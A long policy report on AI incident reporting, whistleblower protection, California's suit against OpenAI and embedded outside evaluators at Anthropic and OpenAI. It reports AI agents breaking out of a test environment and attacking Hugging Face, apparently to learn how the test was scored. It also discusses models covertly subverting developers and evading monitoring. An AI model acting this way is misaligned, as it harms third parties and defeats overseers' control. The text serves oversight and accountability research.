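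In the Australian case, a quarterly report could have come sooner than OpenAI's notice. The second quarter ended on 30 June, so a report due within 30 days would have arrived by 30 July, 42 days after the event and six weeks before the notice. The report would have disclosed the access only if OpenAI had known about it by then and had included it. The American summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk, so a company could leave out an intrusion into a statistics portal.

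The Hugging Face attack is the most likely of the three to have met a legal trigger. No human directed the cyberattack, but nobody has reported deaths, injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so the remaining possible trigger is deception. The agents plainly got around OpenAI's controls, and the exemption for tests of deception might not apply if the test was designed to measure hacking skill. California would still have to decide whether escaping from the test environment involved "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did both, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to notify the state, counting from 20 July.

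The Australian access and Anthropic's breaches probably did not qualify as reportable incidents under California's SB 53, since the published accounts describe neither injuries nor a model deceiving its developer. Access to somebody else's computers is not enough on its own. New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar definition would probably have excluded both events too.

The EU Code is more likely to cover such events because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that applied the Code to the Hugging Face attack would have had five days, until 25 July, to report it. However, the AI Act covers models on the European market, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models.

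A notice also wouldn't have reached everyone who needed it, because SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the owner of the computers. Australia's government could have waited just as long even if OpenAI had met every Californian deadline.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, the researchers at first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their report came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

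The investigation added facts that no incident form covers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

Three people could not read all that material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment and were much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The broad course of the attack can be checked against Hugging Face's own evidence, but conclusions about the attacking agents' goals deserve more caution. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside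 organisations longer-term access.

### Employees as a source of information

Employees often know about a problem before management has decided whether it is an incident. In the invented case, the head of the safety team knew about the log deletions, had objected, and knew of the executive's decision the day he made it. She could inform outsiders without waiting for a launch or a quarterly deadline, but she would risk her job.

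SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or has broken the transparency law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and report to directors and officers every quarter, except any officer the employee accuses.

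If the company punishes an employee, the law makes it easier for her to win in court. She has to show that her warning more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the warning.

The new protection has gaps. The safety head is probably a covered employee, but an engineer who happened to see her memo may not be. An older California law protects the engineer if he reports suspected lawbreaking, but not a danger that breaks no law. To be protected, the safety head would need to believe that three deleted log entries pointed to a possible catastrophe, or that the executive had broken the company's published framework. The new protection doesn't cover telling a journalist or an independent evaluator. A warning to the attorney general is confidential, so the public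 would see at most an anonymous entry in an annual report.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, goes further in that it can protect a worker who goes public. She must usually have reported the breach to the authorities first and not received an adequate response, but she can go public immediately if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

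Confidentiality agreements can stop employees from using even the protected routes. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses these concerns. It bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, and it protects disclosures about some dangers that involve no illegal activity.

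Companies have legitimate secrets, and a policy on sensitive information can protect the public as well as profits. A researcher who revealed exactly how a company monitors its models might help someone evade the monitoring. But the same policy can also stop useful warnings, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it has protected a legitimate secret or blocked a warning.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

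Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on monitoring its models. OpenAI said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

The researchers disputed this in a public letter on 8 October. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Global News reported that Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were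 about safety concerns or speaking out. The day before the letter, a research executive had told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly right, since Korbak might have broken a rule by telling METR something OpenAI considered confidential while believing METR needed to know it. If so, SB 53's employee protections might not help him, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

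The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. The letter warned that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling" the company's open culture. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest response is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing the rule and describing the breach in general terms, without revealing the information itself.

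OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. Again, the public heard about the dismissals but could not see the evidence behind them.

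### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can force a company to produce evidence it would not volunteer. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over how it tested its models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

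In the suit, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". No court has yet tested these allegations. The number is also hard to interpret without a definition of an incident, since it could include minor escapes as well as attacks on other organisations.

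The state is relying on its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which don't require it to show that anything met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to order better monitoring and secure testing, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, so the order and the evidence would matter far more to OpenAI than the money. But courts can count violations in other ways, which could make the total much larger.

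As part of the case, the state can demand internal messages and test records, and question executives under oath. It could then learn who knew about earlier escapes and who decided to continue testing. Outsiders could wait years for this evidence, though. The judge may also keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement could end the case before the evidence becomes public.

OpenAI told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour since the attack. It also said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's breaches give that complaint some support. To test it properly, outsiders would need the other companies' incident counts, based on the same definition as the state's figure of 80.

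## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

California may wait years to see OpenAI's internal messages and test records. An embedded evaluator can read some of the same material as events unfold, without a court order, but sees only what the company agrees to show. Anthropic announced terms for such evaluators in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November.

### How outside testing moved indoors

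Until recently, AI companies mostly called in outsiders near the end of a model's development. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company said that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) as well as the final launch candidates. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, and that testing models before release was not enough by itself to manage their risks.

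More time would not have solved every problem. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies how models respond to being shut down, points out that a tester who finds that a model always allows shutdown can't tell whether the company trained it to do well on exactly that test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives this as one reason evaluators want training data and logs, which companies are reluctant to share.

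When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it also interviewed key employees. METR considered the review a real advance, but warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

In May 2026 METR extended the approach to several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model launches.

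On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

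In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published by The Indian Express. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

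### The steps of an embedded assessment

The company first chooses which organization will assess it, and it may also choose the individual evaluators. Every member of the team from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check the people it lets into its systems, but the same check could keep out a well-informed critic, and the public would probably never hear of it.

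Conflict checks address two worries. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Companies also worry that an evaluator will carry their secrets to a rival. The Reuters story mentions two precautions under discussion: banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once, and having company employees watch them work. Having employees watch would make it hard for anyone to speak frankly to an evaluator.

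The two sides then settle what the evaluators will examine. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that they start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. Its agreement with OpenAI follows this design and covers four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer:

- training did not reward subversion
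- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

A single counterexample would refute any of these claims, but the evaluators may have no right to investigate a problem that none of the claims covers, such as a manager ignoring a warning.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo will struggle to check that promise, because OpenAI decides which reason applies to a file Apollo hasn't seen.

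The analysis can also fail because evaluators lack time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warns that a six-person team with an employee's access also receives an employee's volume of documents. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with them. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had the same problem.

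Next, the company reads the draft and marks what it wants removed. How much it can have removed depends on its agreement with the evaluator. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls within narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns.

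Apollo also can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose, in the invented case, that the head of the safety team tells an evaluator that an executive overruled her. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could not publish this without finding the memo or getting the company to confirm her account. If the company refused, the evaluator could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

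Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This is a serious route of appeal, but the final decision is made inside the organisation being assessed.

A company has some power over the outcome at each of these steps. Redaction gets the most attention, but readers can see that something is missing, and the evaluator can complain. A narrow question or a carefully chosen evaluator leaves no such trace. Independence is therefore easiest to lose unnoticed in the choice of evaluators and the scope of their work.

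### Five minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to set a common standard before the companies announced their terms. Their letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared on 18 September. It lists five conditions:

1. AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on the findings. The evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control.
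2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise. They may disclose where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators make public their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak promptly to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
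4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them. Evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The exceptions protect sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories point to AEF-1, the Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as one way to write down such terms. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio were also early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should help readers compare them with those elsewhere.

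Some signatories would benefit from their own proposal, including Transluce's chief executive and employees of METR and SecureBio, all of whom signed in a personal capacity. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less to gain from more evaluation work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI made separate agreements with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of one, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI and Apollo on the others.

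The first table covers what the evaluators can find out. A dash means that no term was reported.

| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Systems, records and models | Contact with employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | — | Material for one narrow investigation | — |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | — | More information than tier 1 | — |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Six people; no end date reported | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues who work on alignment risks |
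| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and code, and monitoring systems | Only employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
| OpenAI and METR | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected evaluations and past transcripts | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
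| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | — |

The second covers what they receive and what they can tell the public.

| Arrangement | Payment | Company's control over publication | Right to disclose limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | — | Anthropic must approve publication | — |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | — | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact | Can challenge redactions in public |
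| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | None for risk assessments | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories | Can challenge redactions and describe its access |
| OpenAI and Apollo | — | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR | None for risk assessments | — | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | Will report which requests OpenAI refused |
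| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Goodfire will publish some findings | — |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the Forum's fifth condition but doesn't fully meet it. The Forum would allow exceptions for other people's data, while Anthropic also withholds the design of its models. It fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes are high enough.

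OpenAI does better on the second condition because it brought in four organisations with different specialities. But the access it grants is narrower. METR will set its own priorities only within one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In its October proposal, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

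### The argument over "employee-like" access

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Transluce had already said that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. In NPR's report, republished by WXPR as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also objected that none of the four can read Slack, where employees message each other. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

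Mother Jones argued that an investigation isn't truly independent if its subject decides much of what investigators can examine and gives each of them different terms. Mowshowitz was more positive. He called the four organisations good choices and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but he agreed the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

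The critics are right about the promise, since one of OpenAI's own partners rejects the description. But an evaluator with much less access than an employee can still learn much more than an outside tester. Apollo will see how training rewarded a model, and Transluce will see many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Both are good evidence about a model's behaviour. The restrictions limit evidence about people more, because an evaluator would most likely learn that someone had objected to a decision from employees' messages and unplanned conversations.

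### What evaluators stand to gain or lose

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its risk assessments. Its money comes from individuals, charitable organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens to use their models for free in its evaluations, research and engineering. An organisation that relies on such free access could lose it by annoying the company that provides it.

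OpenAI has compensated some earlier assessors more directly. According to a blog post from the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI's 2025 terms provided funding or subsidised computing that never depended on the results. This satisfies one part of the Forum's first condition, but an evaluator whose current payment doesn't depend on its findings can still want another contract.

Future access may matter more to evaluators than money, and even if a company makes no threats, an evaluator can notice what might improve its chances of getting that access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much access to give it next time. SecureBio is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more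 access and freedom to publish afterward.

METR's record shows that a critical evaluator can keep its access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic gave METR its highest tier of access later that year. This is only one case, and few other evaluators could replace METR. A newer organisation might have more reason to fear losing access.

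Commercial ties create a more familiar conflict. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards. That looks like the kind of significant business relationship that the Forum's first condition excludes, although Anthropic had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report.

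Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, will use its platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the main audience for this work is its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is badly placed to judge models it helps fix.

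Accounting firms have had the same conflict of interest. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing it and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. No comparable rule covers AI evaluators, so readers have to look up such business relationships themselves.

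### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. A big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, and an examiner on the premises may notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

One difference between bank examiners and METR is their authority. Bank examiners work for the government, banks are legally required to show them their records, and the examiners can have regulators order changes. METR has access because Anthropic granted it, and it can only publish its findings or try to persuade someone to make changes.

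Banks also have less choice about who examines them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets its money from fees on those banks, but a bank can't pick its examiner or stop paying because it dislikes a finding. A bank can sometimes change regulators, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision. An AI company can switch more easily, by inviting a different evaluator.

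METR has six people at Anthropic, far fewer than bank regulators had inside JPMorgan Chase. The New York Times reported in May 2012 that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Comptroller's office worked there. They still failed to stop a trading unit from losing about $6 billion that year, and none of them worked in that unit's offices. AI companies are much smaller than JPMorgan, so six people may be able to cover more of the company, but a team of any size can miss a problem in a department it never visits.

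Examiners may also come to see things the way the bank does, which economists call capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report, based on interviews with its staff, described examiners who deferred to banks and feared contradicting their own superiors.

Carmen Segarra's case suggests that this culture outlasted his report. As a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, she concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change the finding, and the Fed fired her in 2012. The Fed denied that her findings were the reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether she had been right about Goldman. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of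 her secret recordings, in which Fed officials sounded reluctant to confront the bank.

Even weak on-site examination may be better than none. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied American savings institutions whose regulator moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Many examiners left, so examinations became less frequent. The institutions took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

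Embedded AI evaluators could be easier to capture in some ways. They come from a small field, share technical interests with the people they assess, and may hope to work for the same companies one day. Rotating the staff would help, but few people have the necessary skills. Anthropic also requires that METR researchers who work with it on other projects not see the embedded METR team's material. This protects secrets but leaves fewer colleagues able to notice if the team becomes too trusting.

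Publication partly makes up for this. Bank examination results are mostly confidential, so outsiders can rarely judge whether an examiner was too lenient. METR can publish its reasoning and say where it lacked evidence, so other researchers can criticise its work.

### Audit levels, state law and the White House Accord

Evaluators can mean very different things when they claim deep access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

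The scale separates thoroughness from resistance to deception, while the phrase "employee-like access" doesn't distinguish between them. An ordinary employee's account could give METR everything it needs if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could keep the important files where that account can't reach them. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's would reliably protect against this, because the evaluators still depend on the company to tell them what exists.

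Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so a company will no longer be able to refuse outside assessment or end it after a bad result. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses the auditor and which records the auditor can demand. A company that picks and pays its own auditor, as listed companies do for their accounts, would still have some influence over the result.

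The only federal measure is a voluntary pledge. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The Accord encourages the companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which republished a CNBC report. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord.

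That wording is much looser than the Forum's conditions. A company could satisfy it with a single evaluator who sees one model for a week and needs permission to publish. The Accord also does not specify who pays, an issue that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised with CNBC. One answer would be a fund that all the companies pay into and somebody else distributes, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing for funding.

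### Whether evaluators can see decisions as well as models

Most of these agreements concern models. At OpenAI, the four organisations will study training, evaluations, monitoring and model internals. Apollo will come closest to studying the company's own conduct, because it will see records of how staff intervened in training. But none of Apollo's four claims is about who approves a model for internal use or what happens when a safety team objects.

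METR's remit at Anthropic is wider, since it can publish on the company's practices and incidents as well as its level of risk. Its access is limited here too, because matching a risk assessment team's access doesn't necessarily mean seeing board minutes, pay or executives' private messages, and METR can't see legal advice.

In the invented case, the outcome would depend heavily on which access agreement applied. An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic might well hear about the log deletions from the safety team on the day of the decision. She could ask to see the memo and publish a finding that an executive had overruled the objection within hours. She would probably need another source to learn about the executive's shareholding.

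Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator would hear about it only if the head of the safety team was on the approved list or the company agreed to a conversation. Under Transluce's terms, she might see the three failed tests in a transcript, but she could not publish any results about the model because it was only in internal use. The Safety and Security Committee would receive her full findings, which could be enough to stop the deployment, though the public would not learn why.

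Evaluators could review a company's decisions without seeing every private message. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that they examine at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. A company could add a log of deployment approvals to that list, with any written objections attached. An evaluator could read such a log in an afternoon, and it would contain few technical secrets.

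### Standing access and longer reviews

An evaluator can work inside a company and still carry out a periodic review. Transluce will be at OpenAI for six weeks, until around the middle of January. If OpenAI starts using a new model internally at the end of that month, Transluce may not learn of it until the follow-up assessment. Apollo's stay is longer, at four months, but also temporary, and METR will study a single training run at OpenAI. These reviews are deep but limited to selected periods and models.

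METR's access at Anthropic is the only arrangement that resembles continuous transparency, since no end date has been reported and the team can follow events as they happen. GovAI wants all embedded assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

Even then, the public would receive only periodic disclosure, and its information would go out of date between reports, just as it does when the company writes them. But someone outside the company's chain of command would learn about events sooner, without relying on the company's summary of them.

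How much it helps to have outside evaluators inside a company depends on what they can do between reports. If they find an urgent problem in the first week of a quarter, they need to be able to tell the board at once, and to warn a regulator or the public if the board does nothing. Transluce can take concerns straight to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but METR must let the company make its redactions first. So in an emergency, a short, fixed deadline for redactions would matter as much as the right to publish.

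## One question answered by company reports and by an outside assessment: how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR each reported how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the increase came from AI. This matters for safety because a model that speeds up research helps produce its successor sooner, and the successor may speed up research further. With each round, the company has less time to test a model before using it to build the next one. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its successor without human help.

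Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for how much AI accelerates the company's research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

| Published in 2026 | Document | Latest data | What it measured | Answer |
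|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | 15 July | Speed of research compared with the speed without AI | Significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 22 September | Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | No later than the card | Speed-up from AI | At least 1.5 times, but no sustained doubling |
| Between 22 September and 5 November | Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | No later than the card | Growth in benchmark scores compared with the earlier rate | About 1.7 times |
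| 5 November | METR's assessment | 29 October | The same growth, with newer unreleased models included | 1.9 times |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 | No later than the card | Whether this model meets the threshold | No, but with uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Includes expectations about future models | Whether the company has met the threshold | Yes |

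### What Anthropic published before METR's assessment

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had to estimate how fast its research would be without AI tools, because that speed can't be observed.

The estimate was also getting harder to make. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure their improvement.

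The report's data was a month old when the report came out. It stopped at 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. But the report revealed an internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release and that no system card would have covered.

In the Opus 5.5 card of 22 September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its research attributable to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and cites a figure of about 1.7 from the later Haiku 5.5 card.

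The Haiku figure compares the recent growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores with the earlier growth, whatever caused the change, so it includes the effects of hiring more researchers or finding a better training method. The two figures, "at least 1.5" and then "about 1.7" a few weeks later, therefore don't show that AI's contribution grew.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort as equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training methods, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some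 particularly sensitive topics.

The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

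METR's uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

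The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR saw two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including their models would understate Anthropic's progress.

METR then combined the benchmarks with its other evidence, including evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion covers only tasks with a clear definition of success. METR was less sure what the acceleration meant for open-ended work, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

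### The models that outsiders could not see

METR's estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, to place it on the same timeline as the public models.

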